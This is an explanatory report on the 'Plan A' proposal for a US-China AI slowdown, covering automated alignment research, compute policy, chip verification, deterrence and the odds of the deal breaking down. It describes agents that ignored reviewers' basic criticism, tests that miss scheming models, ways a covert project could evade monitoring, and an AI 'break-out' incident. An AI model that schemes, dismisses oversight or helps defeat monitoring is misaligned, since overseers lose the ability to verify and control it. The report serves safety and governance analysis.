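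*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work that had no score to improve. It took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data has changed too much for a model to handle. An agent worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use and additional money for chips. The human researchers who wrote each original paper then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

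The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents used less than half of their budget. When AI reviewers criticised the basic design of the research, the agents added caveats and carried on. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

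Two papers are a very small sample. The graders had already answered the questions themselves and knew that an AI had written the work. Kapoor and his co-author Narayanan were also sceptical of rapid AI progress beforehand, though they published the reviews so that others could judge. Companies have since released stronger models, which might do better.

Since the same model did well in one experiment and badly in the other, the type of task probably explains much of the difference. Opus 4.8 could improve a score people had already defined, but it was poor at deciding what evidence would answer a question. Plan A needs both abilities, the first for tasks like reducing a known fault in a model and the second for tasks like judging whether an artificial schemer is enough like a real one.

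### Telling good alignment research from bad

Even if AI systems learned to do open-ended research, people might not be able to tell whether the results were right. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this could lead to disaster even if no AI was trying to sabotage the work. Developers could believe a mistaken safety case and release a misaligned model.

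The authors, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, are most concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people tend to judge badly. One is deciding what a test result implies about a model's behaviour in the real world, where nobody can safely check. An agent in the Kirgis experiment made a similar mistake. It tried a few ways to read a warning signal from a model's internal workings, failed, and concluded that no such signal existed. Its human reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". In a safety case, the equivalent mistake would be to run a few tests for scheming, find nothing, and conclude that the model was honest.

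Another difficult task is combining evidence whose errors may be related. If five tests would each miss a scheming model 20% of the time, and their errors were independent, all five would miss it about once in 3,000 cases. But if half of each test's misses came from a mistaken assumption they all shared, all five would miss it about once in ten cases. Treating the tests as independent would then make the overall conclusion far too confident, even if every individual result were correct as reported.

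Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make such errors harder to find. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. AI can also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. A safety case might also depend on more research than anyone could read, or on arguments that people can't follow.

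Human researchers have believed wrong theories for decades too, but in most sciences later experiments expose the error. With a superintelligence, the error might first come to light in a catastrophe. Researchers have proposed two main remedies: train AI on easier tasks and hope that its good judgement carries over to harder ones, or break hard questions into parts that people can check. Neither has been shown to solve the problem of related errors.

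A slowdown would help with some of this. Under Plan A, rival companies could examine each other's research with models they had trained separately, which should make shared mistakes less common. People would also have more time to read the research. AI reviewers might help, since those in the Kirgis experiment found many of the same flaws as the human experts. But the AI reviewers listed the serious flaws among many minor ones. Both papers were also bad, so the experiment couldn't show whether the AI reviewers would recognise a good one.

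The need for human judgement also limits how far AI can speed up the research. If people have to do a third of the work at their own pace, the programme can go at most three times as fast. In the example at the start of this section, a threefold speed-up meant that a well-used five years produced only slightly more research than a poorly used ten. A well-used ten years would then produce 15 years' worth of research, twice as much as a well-used five. The length of the slowdown therefore matters more when more of the work depends on human judgement.

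## Raising capability through more compute or better software

When the parties to a controlled ramp raise the capability ceiling, companies can reach it by training on more chips or by using better algorithms. Plan A adds chips and holds back software progress. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests starting with the reverse, by banning the construction of new chips and chip factories and raising capability slowly through software. Under a third approach, governments would restrict the supply of compute and let algorithms advance as fast as that supply allowed.

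Davidson is broadly sympathetic to Plan A, and *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls his criticism constructive. He mainly disagrees with the plan about what a decade of building data centres would do if the deal collapsed.

### Why Plan A adds compute

Governments can find and guard chips. *Introducing Plan A* points out that only a few companies, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, can design AI chips. But one person can memorize an algorithm and take it out of a company, and under total research transparency nobody would try to keep it secret. Covert projects therefore get much of the gain from better algorithms without doing the research, whereas they fall further behind if companies advance by adding chips.

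One of Plan A's authors estimates that, under total research transparency, covert projects could use about 38% of all progress. This assumes that compute and software each supply half of the progress, and that covert projects obtain 67% of the gains from software (algorithms and data) and 10% of the gains from compute, which are contained in model weights. At the same leak rates, the figure would be about 16% if compute supplied nine-tenths of the progress and about 61% if software supplied nine-tenths.

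Extra compute also pays for safety taxes, such as the fivefold cost of readable reasoning in Kokotajlo's illustration.

Regulators can count chips, which makes compute easier to ration than ideas. Rodriguez and Cox describe a scenario in which countries limit economic growth to one doubling a year by trading permits for compute. A commenter on the Forethought essay adds that software progress is less predictable. One new method that learned from far fewer examples could take a model well past the capability ceiling. Governments would also have to agree on which research was safe, as in the continual learning dispute.

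### Dry tinder

The same chips would speed up an intelligence explosion if the deal broke down. Davidson calls them dry tinder. In his analogy, people stop a fire at the gates of a city and then put up huge flammable buildings to help them study it. If the fire gets in, it will spread much faster than it would have without them.

Davidson starts from the AI Futures Project's own figures. In the scenario, the world's stock of AI compute grows about fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) from 2030 to 2033, then by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040. Three years of fivefold growth multiply the stock by about 125, which Davidson rounds to 100. Another year of fivefold growth and six years at the middle rate of 0.2 orders of magnitude multiply it by about 80, which he also rounds to 100.

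The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold rise in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, a hundredfold rise would make it about 25 times as fast, and a ten-thousandfold rise about 625 times as fast.

| If the deal breaks down in | Compute relative to 2030 | Speed of the explosion relative to 2030 | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
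|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times | About 14 hours |

All three inputs are uncertain. Davidson chose the one-year explosion as an illustration. The growth of compute comes from a scenario, and the 2040 explosion would take about five hours if growth after 2034 followed the high end of the range, or about a day and a half if it followed the low end.

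Plan A's early compute growth is also much faster than recent trends. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected growth of 2.25 times a year through 2027. At that rate from 2030, the compute stock would be only about 11 times as large by 2033, and a one-year explosion would still take a little over two months. Plan A's faster growth presumably depends on AI and robots helping to build the chips.

The result depends most on the fivefold speed-up, because the calculation applies it again for each tenfold rise in compute. If each rise only doubled the speed, a one-year explosion would shorten to three months in 2033 and about three weeks in 2040.

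A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* doubts that the one-year explosion could shrink to a day. If an experiment takes a week, researchers have to wait a week however many chips they own. If a tenth of the one-year explosion were waiting that compute can't shorten, the explosion would take about seven weeks in 2033 and still more than five in 2040. AI researchers might find ways to avoid some of the waiting, but the commenter points out that they would have to find nearly all of them immediately, with no time to check that they worked.

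Even five weeks would be very little time for governments to respond. So the objection makes the shortest figures doubtful without removing the danger.

Unused algorithms could also allow a rapid jump in capability, because a country that broke the deal could immediately use every published method that the Consortium had banned. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement noted that an algorithmic breakthrough would have a much larger effect in a world with abundant compute. In the LessWrong discussion of thezvi's review, a commenter replied that sudden breakthroughs that need far less compute than frontier systems have been rare, and saw no reason for Plan A to make them more common.

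More companies and countries would also acquire enough chips to start an intelligence explosion. Davidson expects this to make the pause less stable. If a rival could secretly reach superintelligence within a week, each government would be tempted to do it first.

How much all this counts against Plan A depends on what would happen without it. Davidson gives two extreme cases. In the first, an explosion in 2030 is already 99% likely to kill everyone, so making it a hundred times as fast could hardly make things worse. In the second, a shortage of chips would have prevented any software-driven explosion, leaving the risk of extinction at only 10%. Building the chips could then cause the explosion that Plan A is meant to prevent.

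### Mutually assured compute destruction

Davidson raised this problem when he read a draft of Plan A, and one co-author accepts that leaving the extra compute in place after a breakdown could easily be more dangerous than never having slowed down. Plan A proposes destroying the new data centres if the slowdown breaks down, an arrangement it calls mutually assured compute destruction.

The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, on China's border, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's chips would keep working only while the other country sent them encrypted "continue" messages. If either country found that the other had broken the deal, it could stop the messages and destroy the other's centres.

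The proposal puts the centres in these places because their owners couldn't defend them there. If the centres were further from the rival, one author argues, the two countries might fight over them, the owner might manage to hold them, or both sides might decide that destroying them was too much trouble. American staff leaving Mongolia would instead wreck the equipment to keep China from taking it, so if the plan worked, nobody would have to bomb the centres.

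Each country would also keep a reserve of chips, called cold storage, beyond its rival's reach. The reserves would roughly preserve the balance of power from before the deal. Davidson gives the shares as 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. The author who defends the locations would like to add some AI safe enough to survive a breakdown, such as models with large safety taxes, along with chips that can run only those models.

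This is a form of deterrence, though it differs from the nuclear kind. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a more similar form called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a country that tries to dominate others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first perhaps by hacking and eventually by attacking its data centres. thezvi regards Plan A's arrangement as a version of MAIM.

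| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | A nuclear attack | A rival's bid for dominance through AI | A serious breach of the deal |
| What the response destroys | The attacker's cities and forces | The rival's AI project | Both countries' new data centres |
| What makes the threat possible | Each country's own weapons | Each country's ability to sabotage the other | Agreed locations and control over each other's chips |

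MAIM doesn't need a treaty, because countries can threaten sabotage without anyone's permission. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends making the threat steadier by placing data centres far from cities, letting rivals see what happens inside them, and stating clearly how a country would escalate. Plan A goes further by having each country build its data centres where the other can easily destroy them. That should make the threat more believable, but both governments would have to agree to a great deal first.

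*To MAIM or not to MAIM* quotes a critic who considers MAIM "fundamentally unstable", partly because, unlike Cold War deterrence, it involves several competing countries. Plan A would face a similar problem once other countries joined.

### Detecting a breach in time

Davidson doubts that the two countries could detect a breach, act on it in time, and bring themselves to do so.

In one hypothetical scenario, a country disables the monitoring and then starts a secret intelligence explosion. It continually copies its new models and algorithms to a safe place, and prepares to defend its own data centres and attack its rival's. If inspectors take several days to notice, the explosion may be over. If they notice halfway through, the country loses its data centres but keeps the discoveries, so it starts the next race well ahead.

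A party trying to evade the slowdown could also use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson therefore proposes that all AI systems refuse to help with such a search. He admits this is awkward, because the people who strengthen the monitoring have to look for the same weaknesses.

The reader who defended adding compute thinks good enough monitoring would solve most of the problems Davidson raises. But one of Plan A's authors acknowledges that growth in compute makes monitoring harder. If secretly using 1% of the chips that exist in 2030 were enough to start something dangerous, the same amount of compute would be 0.01% of the total after a hundredfold increase, and 0.0001% by 2040. Inspectors would then have to account for all but a millionth of the world's compute.

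### Destroying the data centres in time

A country that planned to cheat could secretly disable the mechanism that shuts down its chips, then fly in troops to protect its data centres. Plan A's choice of locations is meant to prevent this, since a site in Mongolia would be hard to defend against China. Davidson would also bar each country from keeping any forces in or near the country that hosts its data centres.

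Placing data centres within a rival's reach works less well with three powers. If Europe caught up, it might put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could not then destroy all of Europe's compute by itself and would have to trust China to destroy the rest. China and Europe could also cheat together, and the United States would have no way to stop them. Davidson offers no solution to this, and the reserves wouldn't help.

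### Choosing to destroy them

Davidson worries most about whether a government would carry out the threat to destroy a cheating country's data centres. Under nuclear deterrence, a country does not attack because the other would attack in return. If Chinese leaders reason the same way under Plan A, fear of retaliation will protect the United States when it cheats. They will not destroy the American data centres, because the United States would then destroy theirs.

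The destruction would also have to cover chip factories and robots, not only data centres. A country that kept its chip factories could soon replace the chips, and one that kept billions of robots could soon replace the factories. Plan A confines factories and robots to zones that the rival can easily attack. By the late 2030s, carrying out the threat could therefore mean destroying most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia has lobbied successfully against American export controls on its chips, and he expects far greater pressure against destroying whole industries.

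For illustration, suppose Chinese leaders think an AI takeover would be ten times as bad as losing the data centres, factories and robots. Destroying them would then be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of a takeover by more than ten percentage points, or by more than five if the reserve halved the loss. A new leader who thought the danger was small might decide to race instead, and an unsure leader might take several days to decide.

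The reserve is the proposal's best reply, since it leaves both countries with some compute after the destruction, but it favors the United States. In the scenario's 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%, a ratio of less than two to one. If only the reserves survived, the ratio would be ten to one. The threat of destruction is therefore quite believable when China cheats, because the United States would gain a much larger relative lead, but less believable when the United States cheats, because China would lose its factories and fall further behind. An American government might even be tempted to end the deal over a doubtful violation.

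As one possible fix, Davidson suggests having highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without waiting for human approval. This would prevent hesitation, but both countries could then lose much of their economies to a false alarm. Governments would also have to trust AI with this power while still trying to find out whether it could be trusted.

### Beginning with software

Davidson's alternative avoids much of this problem by never building the extra compute. Under Plan A, developers would use huge numbers of chips to build very capable models with readable reasoning, which might eventually work out how to make hidden reasoning safe. Davidson would start with less capable models with readable reasoning and ask them to help with the same task. He accepts that this is a serious disadvantage but thinks people will have to learn to align systems with hidden reasoning at some point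 anyway.

He also accepts that software leaks. Companies could keep some of their methods secret and concentrate on algorithms that work only with a lot of compute. They could also design software and chips together, so that the software would run badly on a covert project's chips. The reader who thought Plan A was right to discount small laboratories estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, a covert project would gain little from most leaks, which weakens the case for adding compute. But secrecy would reduce the openness that lets countries judge each other's safety work.

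Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, and he suspects that Plan A isn't sure either. His main argument for beginning with software is that people will know more later. They may find out whether inspectors can detect a breach quickly, whether covert projects can survive, and whether governments would let AI systems carry out the destruction. If governments begin with software and it proves unsafe, they can build more chips. If they begin with chips and the threat of destruction turns out not to be credible, they would have to persuade people to destroy valuable data centres and factories. He therefore recommends beginning with software, because that choice is easier to reverse.

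But the switch from software to chips may be slower than this suggests. Davidson says only that it would "take a while". Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each further tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait between planning new compute and using it. OpenAI's stock of compute, worth over $15 billion, was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects the longer waits to delay it until about 2035.

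A smaller switch would be easier. At 2.2-fold annual growth, a company would need about two years to obtain the fivefold increase in Kokotajlo's example. It would take longer if the ban had closed the factories or sent their engineers into other work. Governments could keep the factories ready, but that would also make it easier to raise capability quickly if the ban ended.

Software progress is also hard to reverse, because researchers around the world will still know the new algorithms. If raising capability through software went badly and governments switched to adding compute, the new chips would run the better algorithms, and so would any covert project. Davidson's argument is therefore strongest if most of the new methods stay secret or need a great deal of compute.

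Governments could also take a middle position and allow only a fivefold increase in compute, enough for readable reasoning in Kokotajlo's example. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would make an intelligence explosion about three times as fast, so one that would have lasted a year would last four months. That is much less dangerous than the 600-fold speed-up of 2040. Safety taxes are a good reason to build some new data centres, but they don't by themselves justify ten thousand times as much compute. Plan A needs the rest to raise capability and produce the wealth that helps to sustain the deal.

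### Letting a chip shortage set the pace

The person who worked on *AI 2040* and favours restricting compute would keep many of Plan A's other measures. Governments would build few new data centres and, instead of trying to stop algorithmic progress, rely on the shortage of chips to slow research, since scientists need chips to test their ideas. This would avoid much of the dry tinder, and officials wouldn't have to decide which algorithms were too dangerous.

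Greenblatt's early 2025 guesses about effective compute suggest a smaller gain than the 15 to 30 years this person expects. Greenblatt guessed that a fixed stock of chips would slow growth from thirteenfold a year to two- or threefold. At that rate, a superintelligence five years away would be about 12 to 19 years away, a gain of 7 to 14 years. Gaining 30 years would probably require the stock to shrink as old chips wore out. Automated AI research could make the gain smaller, because a huge number of automated researchers might get more out of each experiment than people did in 2025.

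*Systematically dismantle the AI compute* proposes removing chips altogether, arguing that this would avoid a choice between mass government surveillance and a world in which terrorists can use AI to make biological weapons. A commenter on Davidson's essay also thinks chips matter more than any pause in software. He believes today's language models learn new skills too slowly to start an intelligence explosion, but the money they attract is paying for an enormous stock of chips, which could all run a much faster-learning method if somebody later found one.

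Another commenter replied that today's models may already be capable enough to design that method. Either way, a shortage of chips would limit how fast the method could spread. The shortage would have less effect if the method needed very little compute, and governments would then have fewer data centres to inspect and less chance of finding the people using it.

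## Whether each side could check the other and the deal would last

Neither the United States nor China would hold its AI companies back for a decade on the other's word alone. Plan A therefore proposes a deal that a government could safely sign even if it expected its rival to cheat whenever possible. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* explains that inspecting licensed data centres is useful only if nearly all AI chips end up in them, so the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and search for existing ones. Each government would also need proof that the other's data centres were running finished models and not training new ones. Governments could begin searching for chips with methods they already have, but they don't yet have the equipment to verify what the data centres are doing.

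### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to control because only a few factories can make them, such as TSMC's in Taiwan, Intel's in the United States and SMIC's in China. The two governments would tell these factories to supply only licensed customers and would send auditors to check. Alexander says something similar is already in place, so the deal would mainly tighten the restrictions and let both countries take part in the audits.

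Most existing chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide from satellites. Some of these data centres use as much electricity as a power plant produces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check, because company publications alone aren't a reliable guide to what is being built. It suggests combining them with other methods, since the images don't show how many chips are inside a building or what they are doing.

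To find the remaining chips, investigators would trace sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC to the final customers. Based on these methods, the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. 80,000 Hours, citing its interview with Kokotajlo, says that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. This second figure measures where the chips are rather than how many investigators could find.

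Smuggling is the obvious weakness of sales records. If a buyer lies about where a chip is going, investigators who rely on the maker's records will look in the wrong place. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) proposes ways to stop AI chips from reaching China illegally. Under Plan A, China would have to declare smuggled chips too, but if the Chinese government meant to cheat, it could leave out the ones it thought American investigators had missed.

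### Proving that nobody is training

The same AI chip can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model, unlike a missile, which is dangerous whoever owns it. Inspectors therefore have to check how a data centre uses its chips as well as how many it has. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) criticises applying the "count-and-cap" approach of arms control to AI for a related reason. It regards AI as a general-purpose technology and argues that arms control was never designed for a competition over compute, chip factories, talent and energy.

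This task would be easier at the start of Plan A, when all new training is paused, because inspectors would only have to check whether a training run was happening, not whether it was safe. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, governments would probably enforce the pause through "inference-only verification", where inference means running a finished model.

In one method, inspectors would record a digital fingerprint of each permitted model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's weights. They would also attach a device to the optical cables connecting a group of chips to the outside that records what goes in and out. Later, they would choose some of these records at random and run the same inputs through the permitted model on a machine they trust. If the outputs match, the chips did the work that the company declared. The inspectors would then add up all the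 declared work. If it accounts for nearly everything the chips could have done, little capacity was left for secret training.

Random checks can catch even rare cheating. If one record in a thousand were false, 5,000 random checks would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. But this works only if the device misses nothing and the company can't predict which records the inspectors will choose.

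Honest companies would also sometimes fail the test. The same model can produce slightly different outputs from the same input, because chips don't always add numbers in the same order, and small rounding errors build up. If inspectors ignore small differences, a cheat could try to hide violations in them. Researchers are looking for ways to control this variation and to detect secret flaws in large numbers of chips. They have proposed many methods but know less about how to combine them so that each covers another's weaknesses. MIRI's suggestion of using cables too slow for training would be useful alongside the test, because a cheat would have to get past both.

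This research doesn't depend on Plan A. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers how governments could verify international agreements on AI. Its 27 authors include researchers at Oxford, Stanford and Harvard.

Alexander, who has recommended grants to organisations developing the monitoring technology, thinks it could be ready in one to two years. 80,000 Hours estimates that the first equipment would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that monitoring would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. That would be $50 million to $500 million for a $50 billion data centre.

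Friedman's account, based on the project's own assessment of verification, is less encouraging. He reports that many essential systems don't exist, and that core work on physical inspections, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring either hasn't started or isn't on track. The same is true of protection against side channels, which are unintended leaks of information through, for example, a machine's power use. Both accounts could be right if Alexander's one to two years begin when somebody funds a serious effort. In that case, a government that waited for the deal before funding the work would lack proper monitoring for the first years of the slowdown. The scenario leaves only about three years between early prototypes and worldwide enforcement.

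Friedman also disputes Alexander's description of the system as "trustless". Officials would still have to trust the original declarations, the inspectors and the monitoring devices, and trust the other country not to use its inspections for spying. The devices may be the hardest to trust, because each country would install them in its rival's data centres. A device made in China might secretly copy American data, while one made in the United States might miss American cheating. Engineers from both countries could take random devices apart before installation, but they would need to be confident of finding a deliberately hidden flaw.

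### What governments could read

A device that records everything entering and leaving a data centre also records people's conversations with AI. 1a3orn objects that Plan A would make these conversations available to governments as readable text. If businesses, engineers and politicians all relied on AI, as Plan A predicts, a government with access to the data centres' cables could watch almost everything they did. 1a3orn compares this to giving the government access to every file on your computer, and asks whether such universal oversight has ever been justified.

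Plan A includes limits on keeping this data. The strongest is zero data retention, under which an AI company doesn't store what users write or what the AI replies. The scenario caps how much compute worldwide can run under each rule. 1a3orn lists these caps in units of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Rule on keeping conversations | Worldwide cap, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Zero retention for consumers | 100,000 |
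| Probabilistic zero retention | 100 million |
| No zero-retention guarantee | 100 billion |

Probabilistic zero retention presumably means that companies keep a random sample of conversations. If the world used all three allowances, about one chip in a million would have the full guarantee and one in a thousand the partial one. In 2029, when the scenario has about 200 million H100 equivalents worldwide, the first two allowances together would cover half of them. So people would have the least privacy in the late 2030s, when they depended on AI most.

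1a3orn also points out that nothing would force the United States or China to respect these limits. Under Plan A, a country that breaks the rules on training risks losing its new data centres, but there is no comparable penalty for reading citizens' conversations. A government could drop the privacy rules and keep the rest of the deal. Because the plan bans new advanced open-weight models, people couldn't avoid the monitoring by running such a model on their own computers.

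An author at the AI Futures Project replied that surveillance would be worse than under Plan A if companies raced, if one company slowed down alone or if the United States sabotaged its rivals. The author argued that under Plan A, more companies in more countries would have frontier AI and the public could see how companies trained it, which would make abuse harder. The author accepted that a full stop was the only alternative with a serious claim to be less frightening. The author also offered two concessions, saying that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open weights and with zero data retention for a much larger share of AI use.

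The concessions answer the complaint about low caps but don't solve the problem of enforcement. Another commenter asked why China would agree to Plan A with privacy rules when the two governments could agree to the same plan without them. The commenter thought that those in power during the negotiations can always change a plan to suit themselves, unless voters understand what is happening and insist on something better.

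The American and Chinese governments would have one selfish reason to protect privacy. Neither would want the other's devices to copy the conversations of its companies and soldiers. Both might prefer a sealed checking machine that reports only whether the outputs match. 80,000 Hours lists privacy-preserving tools of this kind among the things engineers should start building now. Such a machine would keep a foreign government from copying the conversations, but it wouldn't stop a government from ordering its own companies to hand them over in some other way.

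### How large a covert project could be

The AI Futures Project's authors give three main estimates of the danger from covert projects.

| Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 98.5% of existing chips | How many chips governments could trace |
| 0.5% of world compute (median) | How much a competently run Chinese covert project could divert |
| About 20% | The chance that a covert project overtakes the deal, or is on course to, in the first ten years |

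The first figure describes the search at the start of the deal, which would leave 1.5% of chips unaccounted for. A single secret project might not control all of them, since some could be in small businesses and university laboratories. The second figure is a median forecast of how much China could divert if it tried, so it implies an even chance that China could divert more. The authors think the United States could divert a similar share, though they have studied that case less closely.

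The third figure is a probability, so it can't be compared directly with the other two. It is one author's overall judgement, and it depends on whether a government tries to cheat, whether others notice, and how quickly the project can improve its algorithms. If investigators traced 99% of chips instead of 98.5%, they would find a third of the missing chips, but the risk of being overtaken wouldn't necessarily fall by a third.

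In the scenario, a covert project would probably be slow because the legal projects have about 200 times as much compute for research. The world has 200 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2029, about half of them used for AI research, and the branch that follows a covert project gives it about 500,000. But 500,000 is only 0.25% of the world total. A project that diverted the median 0.5% would have twice as many chips, and one with every untraced chip would have 3 million.

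A secret project would also have to stay hidden for years. One author thinks others would very likely discover a project of 500,000 chips even without new technology, and expects reliable lie detectors to settle the question by 2040. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, the critic who wants to dismantle the chip industry put the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at over 70%. That estimate is for a world without new AI chips, and a secret data centre might be less conspicuous in Plan A's far larger AI industry.

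The same critic doubts that either government would try to build dangerous AI in secret, because governments frightened enough of AI to sign such a deal would be too frightened to cheat. Another commenter replied that fear would lower the limit they agreed on more than it would weaken their reasons for breaking it, since each could still gain power by going slightly above the limit. The critic answered that countries sometimes keep their promises even when they could gain by cheating. Plan A also says the chance of a serious attempt may be low, but its 20% estimate suggests that the plan wouldn't rely on this.

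### Open research and secret projects

A covert project could take research from the legal projects instead of inventing everything itself. One author compares how much it could take under three levels of openness. The first is Plan A's total research transparency. Under "filtered transparency", a chosen group of auditors and researchers works for long periods without outside contact and sends out reports with the sensitive parts removed. Under "algorithmic security", the auditors are just as isolated but send out only an occasional yes-or-no signal.

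| Level of openness | Software gains that leak | Model weights that leak | All progress usable by covert projects | Safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

All three totals assume that software and compute contribute equally. Under filtered transparency, for example, covert projects get half of 47% plus half of 1%, or 24%. The author's table labels the software column "defended", but the totals are correct only if the column gives the share that leaks. If the most secretive arrangement's 14% were the share defended, that arrangement would leak 43% of all progress, more than either of the others.

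Moving from total to filtered transparency would reduce the leak by 14 percentage points, but the public would lose more than half of the safety-relevant information. The author considers this a bad trade because regulators need outside experts to help judge difficult safety questions. A government more worried about covert projects might reasonably choose filtered transparency. These percentages are judgements too, and a covert project would still need enough chips to use what it learned.

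Published algorithms could also help people who have no hidden data centre. One commenter on the announcement worries that somebody could use a new technique to make an existing open-weight model dangerously capable. If that took little compute, tracing large numbers of chips wouldn't prevent it, and nobody could take back the model or the technique.

### The odds of a breakdown

The author who puts the covert-project risk at 20% thinks the deal's collapse is a bigger and more neglected danger. In a supplement about how the deal might decline, a co-author estimates about a 50% chance that it will break down or weaken significantly within ten years. Friedman quotes the exact figure as 48%.

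The estimate covers much more than cheating. In several of the imagined failures, the monitoring works but people respond badly to what it shows. For example, regulators defer to the companies they supervise, or officials who want the project to succeed approve weak safety cases. In another, a leader decides to raise capability anyway and dares the rest of the world to stop him.

Alexander's two precedents, the long-lived START treaties and the short-lived Iran nuclear deal, are consistent with even odds. But two cases are too few to confirm that estimate, and neither agreement restricted a technology that businesses all over the world wanted to use.

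If the risk is the same every year, a 50% chance of failure within ten years means a yearly risk of about 7%. The deal would then have an 87% chance of surviving two years, a 71% chance of surviving five and a 25% chance of surviving twenty. The five-year figure matters most for Plan A, because the hold at expert level, when much of the safety research takes place, begins about five years into the deal.

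The annual risk of the deal failing probably wouldn't stay constant. It might be highest at first, while the monitoring is incomplete. If it were 12% for three years and then about 4%, the deal would still have even odds of lasting ten years, but only a 62% chance of lasting five. Or the risk might grow as AI becomes more valuable and new leaders take office. If it were 3% for five years and then about 10%, the deal would have an 86% chance of reaching the hold but would probably fail during it.

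Friedman argues that better monitoring can help show when a country has broken a rule, but can't give a future government a reason to keep accepting the rule. The United States would hold at least two presidential elections during the deal, and a new president might care less about AI risk or more about competing with China. Friedman proposes withdrawal periods and domestic laws that could survive a change of leader.

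Monitoring could even cause the deal to break down if officials misread the results. Suppose inspectors make 10,000 checks a month, and data centres that follow the rules fail one check in a thousand. That would produce about 120 false alarms a year, and a real breach might look like one more. Officials could destroy the deal by treating every alarm as cheating, or miss a real breach because they had got used to explaining alarms away.

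1a3orn contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can show clearly that a missile is in the air. Recognising a dangerous advance in AI might depend on experts, who notoriously disagree. Leaders would also know that their rival could end the deal for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For example, China might destroy both countries' new data centres because it thought the American economy depended on them more, or an unstable American president might do so on impulse.

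The risks of a breakdown and of a covert project overlap, because the discovery of a covert project could itself end the deal, so they don't simply add up to 70%. The author who compares them thinks a successful covert project would do about 1.3 times as much harm as a breakdown. Breakdown would still account for about twice as much of the expected damage, because it is two and a half times as likely. On these estimates, governments would gain more from making the deal last than from hunting for the last few hidden chips.

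The same author thinks the risk of breakdown makes a full stop worse than Plan A. If that risk were 7% a year, a 30-year halt would have about a one-in-eight chance of lasting. For a 50% chance, the risk would have to be about 2.3% a year.

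## What would bring countries and companies to join

A government or company will voluntarily join a deal only if it expects to do better by joining than by staying out. That depends on what it thinks would happen without the deal. A deal that would make the whole world safer could therefore fail because one essential country expected to win without it.

### Three countries with different alternatives

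Suppose, with invented scores, that a catastrophe is worth 0 to everyone and safely winning a race to superintelligence is worth 100. The race has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe. If it ends safely, the leader has an 80% chance of winning and the follower 20%, and every country that doesn't win scores 20. Under a deal, the chance of catastrophe falls to 10%. If the deal goes well, the leader scores 70, the follower 60 and a member without frontier AI 40.

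The leader's expected score is 0.7 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20), or about 59, if it races and 0.9 × 70, or 63, if it joins the deal. The country without frontier AI can stay out while the other two sign. It would still live in a safer world and score 0.9 × 20, or 18.

| Country | Expected score outside the deal | Expected score inside |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 59 | 63 |
| Follower | 25 | 54 |
| Country without frontier AI | 18 | 36 |

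All three countries would join, but the one without frontier AI would do so only because members share the benefits. If membership brought it nothing extra and inspections burdened it even slightly, it would stay out and still benefit from the safety the others provided.

The leader gains least from a deal, so it is the most likely to refuse. If its government put the risk of the race at 20%, racing would score 67.2, more than the deal, and the leader would refuse. The follower gains enough to offer a concession. Raising the leader's score for a successful deal from 70 to 75 would lift the deal's overall score to 67.5, just enough for the leader to join. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said he expects "horse trading" of this kind before any agreement and has no strong opinion about where it should end up.

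### Whether China expects to lose

Scott Alexander argues in *Introducing Plan A* that Chinese leaders share American worries about the speed of AI and are also losing the race, so an enforced tie would favour them. In the example, the deal more than doubles the follower's score.

Kokotajlo doubts that Chinese leaders see their position this way today. He thinks they probably believe time is on their side and don't take loss of control very seriously. More incidents like OpenAI's July break-out might alarm them, or they might conclude that America's advantage in compute will keep them behind until superintelligence arrives, when being even six months behind could matter.

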